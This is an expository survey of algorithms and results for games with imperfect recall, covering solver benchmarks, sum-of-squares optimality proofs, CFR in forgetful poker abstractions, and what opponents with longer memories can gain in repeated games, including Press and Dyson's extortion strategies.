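Each method ran from 12 random starting strategies, and the study reports the median result. A run ended when the KKT gap fell to one millionth, after 6,000 rounds, or at a time limit, usually four hours. The comparison favoured gradient descent, because the researchers tried four step sizes and reported only the fastest. They also included AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps to past gradients, and reported the best of 27 settings. Regret matching had no such advantage, because it has no settings to tune.

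Gurobi, the commercial solver, accepts products of only two variables, so the program builds longer products in stages, for example y = x₁x₂ followed by z = yx₃. Gurobi finished none of the problems with more than about 100,000 nodes.

The table shows the payoff and running time for five of the problems. A dash instead of a time means the method did not finish.

| Problem | Nodes | Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | Regret matching+ |
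|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 13,000 | 10.38, 4 min | 10.38, 0.7 s | 10.38, 4 s | 10.38, 1 s |
| Simulation | 4 million | no result | 14.01, 45 min | 14.01, 21 min | 14.01, 7 min |
| Detection | 2.2 million | no result | 16.20, — | 15.87, 23 min | 16.36, 3 h 13 min |
| Random | 7,000 | 0.53, 25 min | 0.49, 5 s | 0.50, 0.4 s | 0.50, 0.3 s |
| Random | 23 million | no result | 0.94, 3 h 37 min | 0.97, 13 min | 0.96, 23 min |

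The paper says regret matching is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Its running times suggest a smaller gap on the problems both methods finished, where regret matching+ was usually less than ten times as fast and on a few was slower. But regret matching+ finished 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for gradient descent, and the running times exclude the time spent trying other step sizes. AMSGrad finished 98% of the problems.

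Regret matching+ also tended to find better strategies. On 70% of the problems, it matched the best payoff that any method found, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent. The differences in payoff were mostly small. On the simulation problems, all these methods reached the same payoffs, and on the largest detection problems, regret matching+ had a payoff about 1% higher than gradient descent.

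In a typical run, the faster methods also found the optimal payoff on every simulation and detection problem that Gurobi solved. They can't be relied on to do so, because all of them stopped at least 5% below the optimum on the random problem with 7,000 nodes. For a problem with millions of nodes, nobody knows how far the reported payoffs are from the optimum.

### Proving that a strategy is best

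To prove that no strategy earns more than some number t, it is enough to show that t − U is never negative, where U is the player's payoff polynomial. A square is never negative, so one way to do this is to write t − U as a sum of squares. For the absentminded driver,

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

This proves that he cannot earn more than 4/3, and that only p = 2/3 earns that much. Some proofs also need the fact that probabilities cannot be negative. On the road with three exits,

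8/9 − 6c²(1 − c) = 2(c − 2/3)² + 6c(c − 2/3)².

The last term is a square multiplied by c, and c is never negative, so 8/9 is the best possible payoff, which the first-order methods cannot prove.

*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* automates the search for such proofs. For a fixed limit on the degree of the polynomials in the proof, finding the lowest provable t is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices for which standard solvers exist. Each increase in the limit gives a bound that is at least as good but makes the program much larger. If the solution meets a condition that the solver can check, the bound is exact and the solver can extract an optimal strategy.

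The paper gives several guarantees for one-player games:

- The bound always approaches the best payoff as the level rises.
- For almost all payoffs, a version that adds the first-order conditions for an optimum becomes exact at some finite level.
- Without absentmindedness, a version restricted to pure strategies is exact at level ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the number of infosets.
- The first level is exact if the payoff is SOS-concave. This means that a certain sum-of-squares formula proves that the payoff curves downwards everywhere.

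The third guarantee is weaker than it looks because, at level ℓ + 1, the matrices can have as many rows as the player has pure strategies, and a program could instead try every pure strategy. The method is still useful because a much lower level is often enough. In experiments on random polynomials with three actions per infoset, a proof of degree no higher than the payoff's was always enough.

Even so, the running time rises steeply with the number of infosets and the degree of the payoffs. For payoffs of degree 4, the solver took about 4 seconds with six infosets and 44 minutes with nine. With six infosets, raising the degree from 4 to 6 increased the time from about 4 seconds to 28 minutes. A larger version of the driver's problem, with three infosets that the driver passes through twice each, was easier, and the method solved all 100 random examples in less than two seconds on average.

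For games with several players, the paper searches for a Nash equilibrium in a loop. The algorithm selects a strategy for each player that satisfies the first-order conditions, then checks whether any player has a better reply. If one does, it adds a constraint that rules out the current candidate but no equilibrium, and tries again. The loop ends when a candidate passes the check or when no candidates remain. Running out of candidates proves that the game has no equilibrium. Without absentmindedness, a single program can include all the checks from the start.

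### Branch and bound for maxmin strategies

In a game with no equilibrium, such as the penalty shoot-out, a designer may still want the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* introduced the first algorithm that approximates this strategy for games without absentmindedness.

With perfect recall, a maxmin strategy is the solution of a linear program, which has one variable for the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions. A forgetful player can reach the same infoset by several sequences and must behave in the same way after all of them. For each such sequence s and action a, this adds the constraint

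r(s followed by a) = r(s) · x(a),

where r is the probability of a sequence and x(a) is the probability of a at that infoset. Because the constraint multiplies two variables, the program is bilinear and no longer easy to solve.

The algorithm first allows x(a) to differ slightly between sequences, which makes the program linear again and gives an upper bound. It then adjusts the solution so that the player behaves consistently, and computes the opponent's best reply to get a lower bound. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the range of some x(a) into smaller parts and repeats the process in each.

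The two-button game with an opponent shows how this works. Let p and q be the probabilities of pressing left first and second.

1. If q can take any value from 0 to 1 and may differ after each first press, the player can always repeat its first press. The upper bound is therefore 1/2, as for a player with full memory.
2. Restrict q to the range from 0 to 1/2. The player now wins with probability at most p/2 when the opponent names left and at most 1 − p when it names right. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 2/3, which lowers the upper bound to 1/3.
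3. Split this range again. Between 0 and 1/4, the upper bound is only 1/5. Tossing a coin at each press already guarantees 1/4, so the algorithm can discard this part. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the upper bound is 0.3, and the search continues there.

The upper half of the range works in the same way. When the bounds are within the permitted error, the algorithm stops.

Reaching this guarantee can take exponentially many steps. In the 2016 study, the algorithm typically solved random games with about 5,000 nodes in a few minutes. For games with four actions per move, the average was 185 seconds, but this excludes games unfinished after two hours. The algorithm hit that limit 30 times in an experiment that averaged over at least 100 finished games. If the opponent has perfect recall or A-loss recall, the linear program grows only polynomially with the game. Otherwise, it may need a separate constraint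 for each of the opponent's pure strategies.

Members of the same group later designed versions to scale further. According to *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, a 2017 version combined branch and bound with incremental strategy generation, which starts with a few strategies and adds others only as needed. The same paper says a 2018 version used A-loss recall to approximate maxmin strategies. The sum-of-squares method does not fully replace these algorithms. In the shoot-out, it could prove that no equilibrium exists, but its loop would not give the shooter a strategy for protecting herself.

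### Teams that can agree on a plan

Team members who cannot talk during play may still be able to talk beforehand. They can then toss a coin to choose a joint plan and remember it. This is a mixed strategy, which is natural for a team but unrealistic for a program that really forgets.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* gives an example. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to Alice. She sends a one-bit message that both her teammate Bob and their opponent can read. Bob and the opponent then guess the bit. The team earns 1 if Bob is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise. If Alice and Bob randomise separately, they can guarantee no more than −1/2 on average, because the opponent learns anything Bob learns from the message. If they toss a coin beforehand to decide whether Alice will tell the truth or lie, Bob always knows the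 bit and the opponent can only guess, so the team guarantees an average of 0.

The paper turns such a game into one with perfect recall by imagining a coordinator who knows only what the teammates know in common. The coordinator tells each player what to do for everything that player might have seen, for example "send the true bit". It also tracks its belief, the set of nodes that play may have reached. If Alice's message is 1, the belief contains one node if she was told to send the true bit, and two nodes if she was told always to send 1.

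This "belief game" can be exponentially larger than the original. But different instructions can lead to the same belief, so the paper stores each belief only once, in a graph called the team belief DAG. The size of the graph is at most on the order of

N · (b + 1)^(k+1),

where N is the number of nodes in the original game and b is the largest number of actions at any move. The number k measures how much some teammates can know that others do not or, for a single player, how much it can forget. In a game with 10,000 nodes and three actions per move, the formula gives about 2.6 million for k = 3 and 42 billion for k = 10.

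A team game therefore stays tractable when its members share most of their information. They must also always know how many moves have taken place, which rules out absentmindedness. Under these conditions, the standard methods for perfect-recall games work on the graph, and in the paper's experiments they were much faster than earlier approaches when k was small. The dependence on b is hard to avoid because, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no algorithm's running time can be polynomial in N apart from a factor that depends only on k.

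If the members can't share a coin toss, they may be unable to carry out the solution. This isn't a problem when the team faces only chance, because some pure plan, which needs no coin toss, is then optimal.

### Checking an answer

The check that needs the least computation is whether the player could gain by changing their action on a single visit. The possible gain at each infoset is the largest D(a) value minus the weighted average of the D(a) values. For a driver who continues with probability 1/2, this is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the strategy is not a CDT equilibrium. The check can reveal that a program stopped too early, but it can't rule out a poor equilibrium, such as always exiting on the road with three exits.

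Restarting from many random strategies can help with that. The sum-of-squares paper ran gradient descent 100 times on each of its random polynomials and compared the results with the proven optimum. On average, between 71% and 88% of the runs reached it, depending on problem size. If 72% of runs succeed on a game, the chance that five independent runs all miss is less than 0.2%. On some polynomials, though, only about 1% of runs succeeded. At that rate, the chance that 100 runs all miss is about 37%. Trying both gradient descent and regret matching can also help, since they can get stuck in different places.

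Proving that a strategy is optimal requires an upper bound on the payoff, even when runs agree. A sum-of-squares relaxation gives a valid bound at every level, even if it is not yet exact. For larger games, a simpler bound is the best payoff the same player could get with its memory restored, but this can be very loose. In the safety-testing example, this bound is 6.76, although no forgetful strategy earns more than about 2.43.

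## Simplifying large games by forgetting

Around 2009, poker programmers began making their programs forget on purpose, because remembering everything took too much memory. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ infosets, and storing a single strategy for it would take petabytes. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018) calls memory the main bottleneck in computing optimal strategies for games of this kind. Programs therefore solve a smaller abstraction of the game and use its strategy in the original.

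### A fixed memory budget

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and there are four rounds of betting. The dealer reveals three shared cards before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A typical abstraction sorts hands into groups, called buckets, by how likely they are to win. The program plays every hand in a bucket the same way, but it still remembers all the bets.

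With perfect recall, the program also has to remember which bucket its hand was in during each earlier round. With ten buckets per round, that makes 10,000 combinations by the fourth round. In *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues proposed dropping the old buckets and sorting the current hand afresh each round.

*Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) compares two abstractions of almost equal size. The number of information sets in each round is the number of buckets times the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision in that round.

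| Round | Betting sequences | Buckets with recall | Infosets with recall | Buckets without recall | Infosets without recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 169 | 1,352 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 630 | 1,000 | 630,000 | 9,000 | 5.67 million |
| 4 | 5,670 | 10,000 | 56.7 million | 9,000 | 51.03 million |
| Total | | | 57.3 million | | 57.3 million |

The last round uses nearly all the memory. Removing one bucket there frees 5,670 infosets, enough for nine more buckets in the third round or 81 in the second. The forgetful program can give up a tenth of its last-round buckets and, in exchange, distinguish all 169 essentially different starting hands and make much finer distinctions in the two middle rounds. A program with perfect recall that distinguished all 169 starting hands would have room for only four new buckets in each later round.

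### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard way to solve such an abstraction is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Both players start by choosing at random, and CFR then runs regret matching at every infoset, using counterfactual values in place of the values D(a) from one-player games. The counterfactual value of an action a is the sum of P₋(h) · U(h, a) over all nodes h in the infoset. As before, U(h, a) is the expected payoff after taking a at h, but P₋(h) is the probability of reaching h counting only the moves of chance and the opponent. Because P₋(h) leaves out the player's own probability of reaching h, CFR can improve play at infosets that the current strategy avoids.

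Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, set out why this works with perfect recall. A player's overall regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. Regret matching makes the average regret at each infoset shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With perfect recall, a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its infosets, so

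average regret ≤ Δ · n · √A / √T.

Here Δ is the range of the payoffs, n is the number of the player's infosets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, if this average is at most ε for both players, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

Regret still shrinks at each infoset when a player forgets, but the sum of these regrets no longer limits the overall regret. With perfect recall, the player took the same earlier actions to reach every node in an infoset, so leaving out the probability of those actions changes all the values by the same factor. A forgetful player may have reached the nodes by different actions, so each node's weight depends on the probability of the player's own earlier actions, which CFR leaves out.

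Waugh and colleagues point out another problem with averaging. In the two-button game, pressing left twice and pressing right twice each earn 1, but the average of these two strategies earns only 1/2.

### How the method can fail

With different payoffs, CFR's average loss in the two-button game can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a match earns 0 and a mismatch loses x. At the second press, CFR gives equal weight to the node after a left press and the node after a right press, whatever the player did first. Each action produces a match at one node and a mismatch at the other, so the two actions always have the same value and CFR keeps choosing between them at random. The player loses x/2 on average, although pressing left twice would lose nothing.

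*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* gives an example in which a forgetful player with A-loss recall faces an opponent and can guarantee itself a payoff of −1. But CFR can settle on a pair of strategies in which the player chooses at random at two infosets, the opponent does not randomise, and no infoset has any counterfactual regret. As one number in the payoffs is raised, the player's result under these strategies becomes arbitrarily worse than −1.

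Lanctot and colleagues show step by step how CFR reaches a deadlock in another game. Chance deals card A, B, C or D with equal probability. The player learns only whether the card is from the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and can pass for 0 or continue. If the player continues, the opponent sees the card and can stop the game. With the stopping payoff set to 0.2, the opponent gains 0.2 by stopping on A or D and loses 0.2 by stopping on B or C. If the opponent doesn't stop, the player, who has now forgotten the pair, chooses left or right. Left wins 1 on B and loses 1 on C, and right does the opposite.

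The player starts by choosing left and right equally often, so continuing is worth nothing to the opponent. The opponent soon stops on A and D and continues on B and C. The player then loses money on average by continuing with either pair, so it always passes. CFR still gives B and C equal weight at the last choice, so left and right remain tied and the strategy stops changing. But the player could pass with the first pair, continue with the second and always choose right. It would win 1 on C and lose 0.2 on D, which averages 0.2 over the four cards. CFR would have to change its play at two infosets at once to find this strategy.

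### Conditions that restore a guarantee

Lanctot and colleagues prove that CFR does work for some forgetful players. They compare the abstraction with a version in which the player remembers everything, normally the original game. For any two infosets that forgetting merges, it must be possible to pair the endings that follow one with the endings that follow the other so that:

- the payoffs of paired endings are proportional;
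- their chance probabilities are proportional;
- the opponents pass through the same infosets and take the same actions on both paths;
- from the merged infoset onwards, the player does the same.

A game that meets these conditions is called well-formed. The altered two-button game fails the first condition, because pressing left makes a match after a left press but not after a right press. The four-card game fails the third, because the opponent can see which card the player has.

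Die-roll poker can be simplified by forgetting. Each player privately rolls one die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the second round, a player can forget the first roll and remember only the total. A 1 followed by a 5 leads to the same payoffs as a 4 followed by a 2, and the opponent sees neither roll. Forgetting reduces the infoset-action pairs that CFR stores from 2,610 to 860, and in the experiments CFR reached the same regret as with full memory.

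The guarantee bounds regret in the original game, not just the abstraction, even if the opponent remembers everything. If the payoffs are only roughly proportional, the bound gains an extra term that more rounds of CFR cannot remove. Suppose an abstraction merges 1,000 pairs of infosets with equal chance probabilities, and the payoffs in each pair differ by up to 0.01. The extra term would be 1,000 × 2 × 0.01 = 20, which makes the bound useless if payoffs only range from −1 to 1.

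Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, prove tighter bounds for a wider class of games. They also allow merged infosets to differ in their chance probabilities. The payoff error in their bounds grows with the number of infosets a player can meet in one play, while the earlier bound grows with the number in the whole game. It also weights each payoff difference by how likely play is to reach it. The bounds hold for any method that finds an equilibrium of the abstraction, and for strategies with low counterfactual regret. In experiments on a dice version of poker, the bound ranged from about the size of the actual regret to about 100 times as large.

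Some methods work in practice even though neither guarantee covers them. Johanson and colleagues note that the usual poker abstractions fall outside the class that Lanctot and colleagues studied. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the dice-bidding game Bluff with players who remembered only the last eight bids. Forgetting the earlier bids breaks the condition on opponents, but it cut memory use by 85% with only a very small increase in regret.

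### Testing a strategy in the full game

Without a useful guarantee, a tester can learn how safe a strategy is only by measuring it. The tester applies each bucket's strategy to every real hand in that bucket, then computes a best response by an opponent who sees the full game and remembers everything. Exploitability is measured against the value of the full game, not the value of the abstraction.

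Low exploitability in the abstraction proves little about the full game, because a real opponent can see information that the abstraction hides. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player has one private card, and one shared card appears between the two betting rounds. The game is small enough to solve exactly. The abstractions have perfect recall, and the coarse view groups jacks with queens.

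| Player's view when solving | Opponent's view when solving | Exploitability in the full game (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0 |
| Coarse | Full | 69.0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 272.2 |
| Full | Coarse | 348.9 |

When both players have the coarse view, the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the abstraction, so no opponent within it can exploit the strategy, but a real opponent can win 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand. If only the player gets the full view, the resulting strategy is even more exploitable. This is the abstraction pathology, in which a finer abstraction produces a worse strategy.

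A player with a better view keeps all its old strategies and gains new ones. But the solver picks a strategy that does well against the opponent in the abstraction, who makes mistakes a real opponent would not. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) note more generally in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* that simplifying an opponent's view builds in assumptions about how the opponent will act.

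The pathology disappears if the opponent keeps the full view during solving. The player's equilibrium strategy is then the least exploitable one their own view allows, so refining that view cannot make the strategy more exploitable. But in a game as large as hold'em, giving even one player the full view usually takes too much memory. The proof also requires perfect recall. If the player forgets, the abstracted game may have no equilibrium, and CFR may not find the player's maxmin strategy.

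### What early poker experiments measured

The first tests of forgetful poker programs measured winnings against other programs. In limit hold'em, Waugh and Zinkevich's group found that a forgetful program tied with a program of the same size that remembered its earlier buckets. Forgetting helped once the researchers used the freed memory to describe the shared cards. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, the forgetful program won by 327 thousandths of a small bet per hand. It also beat a perfect-recall program about five times its size, by 134 thousandths. The researchers suggest that exact knowledge of the current hand matters more when an opponent can bet everything at once. Forgetful programs from the group won two events at the 2008 AAAI Computer Poker Competition.

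A strategy that beats particular programs may still be easy to exploit, so Johanson and colleagues computed exact exploitability in full limit hold'em, using the two abstractions of about 57.3 million infosets described above. They also used the training method CFR-BR, in which the opponent plays a best response in the full game in every round of training. With perfect recall, this converges to the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent. The table gives the results for their most successful way of grouping hands, in thousandths of a big blind per game.

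| Abstraction | Ordinary CFR | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers earlier buckets | 282.9 | 84.0 |
| Forgets them, same number of buckets per round | not reported | 89.8 |
| Forgets them, more buckets in early rounds | 282.4 | 64.8 |

Forgetting alone made the strategy slightly more exploitable, but moving the saved memory to earlier rounds made it 23% less exploitable than that of the program that remembered. CFR-BR has no guarantee for forgetful players, so an even less exploitable strategy may exist in that abstraction.

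With ordinary CFR, the programs with and without recall were almost equally exploitable, even though the forgetful one won by 24.8 thousandths of a big blind per game when they played each other. A better abstraction therefore does not guarantee a less exploitable strategy if the training opponent has the same limited view. Forgetting did not help with every method of grouping hands. With the simplest of the six methods tested, the forgetful program was more exploitable even after CFR-BR training, at 94.8 compared with 89.6 for the program with recall.

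### Restoring part of the past

Later programs often ignored the past completely when grouping hands. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach through DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, three programs that beat professional players. It then calculates how many hands such a method could distinguish even with unlimited memory. The table compares this with the number of hands that differ by more than a swap of suits.

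| Round | Different hands | Classes if the past is dropped | Classes if the past is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| 2 | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| 3 | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| 4 | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

A method that drops the past describes a hand by its possible futures. In the fourth and last round no more cards will come, so the method describes a hand only by how often it wins, ties or loses against the cards an opponent might hold. Many hands with very different histories have the same frequencies, so the method has far fewer classes in this round than in the second. Adding the class that a hand belonged to in each earlier round separates many of these hands again.

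To measure the effect on exploitability, Fu and colleagues designed Numeral211 hold'em, a smaller game with 40 cards and three betting rounds. An abstraction that drops the past has 3,957 classes in the last round, compared with 51,228 for one that keeps it. The researchers solved the game once with both players using the abstraction and once, to guard against the pathology, with the opponent keeping the full view. Both times, the strategy that dropped the past was clearly more exploitable than the one that kept it, which came close to a strategy that lost no information.

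In this comparison, the program that used earlier rounds had about 13 times as many classes in the last round, so its advantage could have come from the number of classes alone. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with equal numbers of classes. Its method describes a hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning now and in earlier rounds. It compares two hands in each round by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of chances into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Going from a loss to a tie is one step, and from a loss to a win is two. If one hand wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, and another wins and loses equally often, the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

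The method then adds up the distances for each round, using chosen weights, and groups similar hands. It can produce any number of groups, so the researchers could use the same number in the last round, 3,957, as the abstraction that drops the past. The strategy that used some history was less exploitable than the one that used none, even with the worst weights they tried.

They also compared the method with two standard ones that ignore the past, allowing each only 100, 225 and 396 classes in the three rounds. Their method was again less exploitable with every set of weights. The best weights were 16 for the current round, 4 for the previous one and 1 for the first, so a little information about the past helped, but the present mattered most. The program is still forgetful, because it keeps only a rough summary of its earlier hands.

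These results come from a game with 62,020 different hands in the last round, compared with about 2.4 billion in Texas hold'em. The researchers chose the smaller game because building many abstractions of hold'em and measuring their exploitability would take too much computation, so they did not measure how much a partial memory would help in hold'em.

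## What an opponent who remembers can gain

The poker tests measured what an opponent with full memory could win when each hand was a separate game. If the same two players meet many times, the opponent can also use what happened in earlier rounds. It can repeat an attempt until it succeeds, predict the other player's next move, or steer a player that learns from experience.

### Repeated attempts

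Suppose a player should always refuse a certain request, but grants it by mistake with probability 1% each time and forgets every refusal. The probability that it grants at least one of n requests is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 63% for n = 100. All the requests belong to the same infoset, so the player cannot treat the hundredth differently from the first. The opponent also faces the same calculation every time. If success is worth 1,000 to the opponent, each request is worth 10 on average, and as long as a request costs less than that, it pays to keep asking.

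A player that counts refusals can stop considering the request after the third refusal. This lowers the probability that it ever grants the request to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Without a counter, the player would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to about 0.03% to get the same protection over 100 requests. But the counter only works if the player recognises the opponent. An opponent who returns under a new name gets three more requests each time, and with 34 names its chance of success is back to about 64%.

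So far the opponent has needed no memory, because the player's mistakes were random. Suppose instead that the player always grants one wording of the request and always refuses 99 others. An opponent who forgets what it has tried, and picks a wording at random each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. An opponent who keeps a list of the wordings it has tried is certain to succeed within 100 tries, and needs about 50 on average.

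### Predictable play

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, and the second player wants them to differ. The first player's maxmin strategy is to toss its coin, which guarantees an average of 1/2. If it tosses again in every round, its past moves don't help predict the next one, so even an opponent with a record of a million rounds can't hold it below 1/2 on average.

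The same defence works in every repeated zero-sum game with two players. A player with no memory can guarantee the value of the one-round game on average by drawing each move afresh from the one-round maxmin strategy. A longer memory cannot guarantee more, because the opponent can protect itself in the same way. But a player who uses this defence gives up the chance to profit from an opponent's mistakes.

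The defence requires new randomness in every round. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) describes how Neyman and Okada analysed players with too little randomness, using a measure of unpredictability called strategic entropy. In zero-sum games, an opponent without this limit can profit from the shortage, but in other games it sometimes cannot, because predicting a player's move does not always help the opponent.

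A deterministic (non-random) rule with bounded recall amounts to a table that lists one move for every possible record of the last k rounds. In matching pennies, each round has four possible outcomes, so the table has 4ᵏ entries. An opponent who knows k can learn the table by watching. After the first k rounds, it can mispredict a move only when a record comes up for the first time, so it makes at most 4 mistakes for k = 1, 64 for k = 3 and about a million for k = 10. After its last mistake, it wins every round.

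### How much more memory the opponent needs

The player can make this harder by hiding which rule it uses. In the standard model, each player chooses a deterministic rule at random (a mixed strategy). *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies* (Lehrer, 1988) studies this model for players who remember only the most recent rounds.

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studied players that are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. Unlike a player with bounded recall, an automaton can remember one old event indefinitely, for example by entering a "never cooperate again" state and staying there.

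The table gives the thresholds for both kinds of memory. The results in the middle column hold in the limit as both players' memories grow.

| Player's memory | Opponent gains almost nothing | Opponent can treat the player as fully predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Last k rounds | Recalls m ≥ k rounds, with ln(m)/k shrinking to 0 | m is exponentially larger than k |
| n states | Has Q ≥ n states, with ln(Q)/n shrinking to 0 | Q is at least about exp(c·n·ln n), for some constant c |

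An opponent with n² or even n¹⁰ states therefore gains almost nothing once n is large enough. In the proof, the player draws n moves from its maxmin strategy before the game and repeats this sequence forever. The opponent sees the whole sequence in the first n rounds, but it can exploit the repetition only if it still remembers the moves when the sequence starts again. If the sequence is 1,000 coin tosses, an automaton with a million states can retain only about 20 tosses' worth of information. Ben-Porath shows that, from any one starting state, the opponent's chance of doing much better than the one-round value falls exponentially with n. So the sum of these chances over all the opponent's states is tiny unless the number of states also grows exponentially.

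For the right-hand column, Ben-Porath builds a large automaton that first identifies which machine it faces and then plays the best reply to each of that machine's moves. In matching pennies there are 2ⁿ · n²ⁿ automata with n states, and the construction needs at most n times that many states. That is at most 128 states for n = 2, about 1.6 billion for n = 5 and about 10²⁴ for n = 10.

These thresholds give little protection to a player with a very short memory, because an opponent can easily obtain an exponential advantage over two states. They also leave a gap between the two columns. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) fills that gap for bounded recall with a formula for the long-run value in terms of the one-round game, the duration of the repeated game and both players' recall.

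The opponent's advantage depends on what it can observe. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) studies players who each choose a repeating sequence in advance and never react. Suppose the opponent knows the player's sequence in matching pennies, but its own sequence must repeat at least every 10 rounds. If the player's sequence is equally short, the opponent can choose the opposite and win every round. But if the player repeats eight heads and eight tails, the player wins at least half the rounds in the long run, whichever sequence the opponent chooses. With bounded recall, remembering one more round than the opponent is enough for the player to win close to half the rounds when both memories are long.

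### More than one opponent

Memoryless play is less safe against several opponents. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) gives an example in which the player and two opponents each choose heads or tails, and the player loses 1 if both opponents match its choice. If the opponents toss separate coins, the player loses 1/4 on average. If they can secretly agree on a side each time, the average loss is 1/2.

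Opponents who cannot talk might coordinate by using earlier moves as a shared code. A player that remembers everything sees the same code, so this doesn't help them against it. But if the player has forgotten those moves, the opponents may coordinate without its noticing. Tossing a coin in every round guarantees only that the player loses no more than 1/2, so in this game a player with a good memory can do better than one that randomises independently.

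Bavly and Peretz prove that a player with a long enough memory can avoid the extra loss caused by opponents' coordination. If the opponents recall at most k rounds and the player recalls m, that loss is at most proportional to √(k/m), apart from an error that vanishes as memories grow. Making the player's memory a hundred times longer cuts this bound to a tenth.

### When a longer memory gains nothing

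William Press and Freeman Dyson reached a different result about memory in 2012, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round, so it consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

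Press and Dyson showed that against a fixed memory-one strategy, an opponent with a longer memory can do no better in the long run than an opponent that also looks back one round. To see why, let p(s) be the probability that the fixed player cooperates after outcome s, and q(h) the probability that the opponent cooperates after the full history h. If h ends in s, both cooperate next with probability p(s) · q(h). Now average over all histories that end in s, weighted by how often they occur. Since p(s) is the same for all of them, the result is

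p(s) · q̄(s),

where q̄(s) is the average of q(h). The same step works for the other three outcomes. An opponent that ignores everything before the last round and cooperates with probability q̄(s) therefore produces the same long-run mix of outcomes, and both players earn the same as before.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a related result for longer memories. If a player's opponents use fixed strategies that depend only on the last k rounds, the player has a best reply that also depends only on those rounds. They determine the probabilities of the opponents' next moves, so remembering earlier rounds can't improve the reply. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025) reports that, under certain conditions, a player can reply optimally while remembering even less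 than its opponent.

These results concern an opponent that already has a good reply. An opponent that doesn't know the four probabilities needs some kind of record of many rounds of play to estimate them. Press and Dyson's result is therefore compatible with the earlier example of copying a deterministic table, where the opponent needs a long memory to learn the table but then needs only the last k rounds to exploit it.

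### An extortion example

Press and Dyson also found memory-one strategies, which they called zero-determinant strategies, that fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. Some of these are extortionate, meaning that the player using one gains several times as much above the mutual-defection payoff as the opponent does.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) tested an extortion strategy with a factor of three in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. The strategy's probabilities are 9/13 and 7/13 (rounded to 0.692 and 0.538 in the paper).

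| Last round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | The same, minus 1 if it has just cooperated | (Its payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | −1 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/13 | 7/13 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long game, the extortioner's average rate of cooperation is practically the same whether one counts from the first round or the second. The third column gives the expected change in cooperation from one round to the next, so its average over the whole game must approach zero. The last column is exactly 13 times the third, so its average approaches zero too. In the long run, therefore,

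extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1),

whatever the opponent does and however much it remembers.

If the opponent always defects, both players earn 1. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent earns about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. Always cooperating is the opponent's best reply, even though it earns much less than the 3 each player would get from mutual cooperation.

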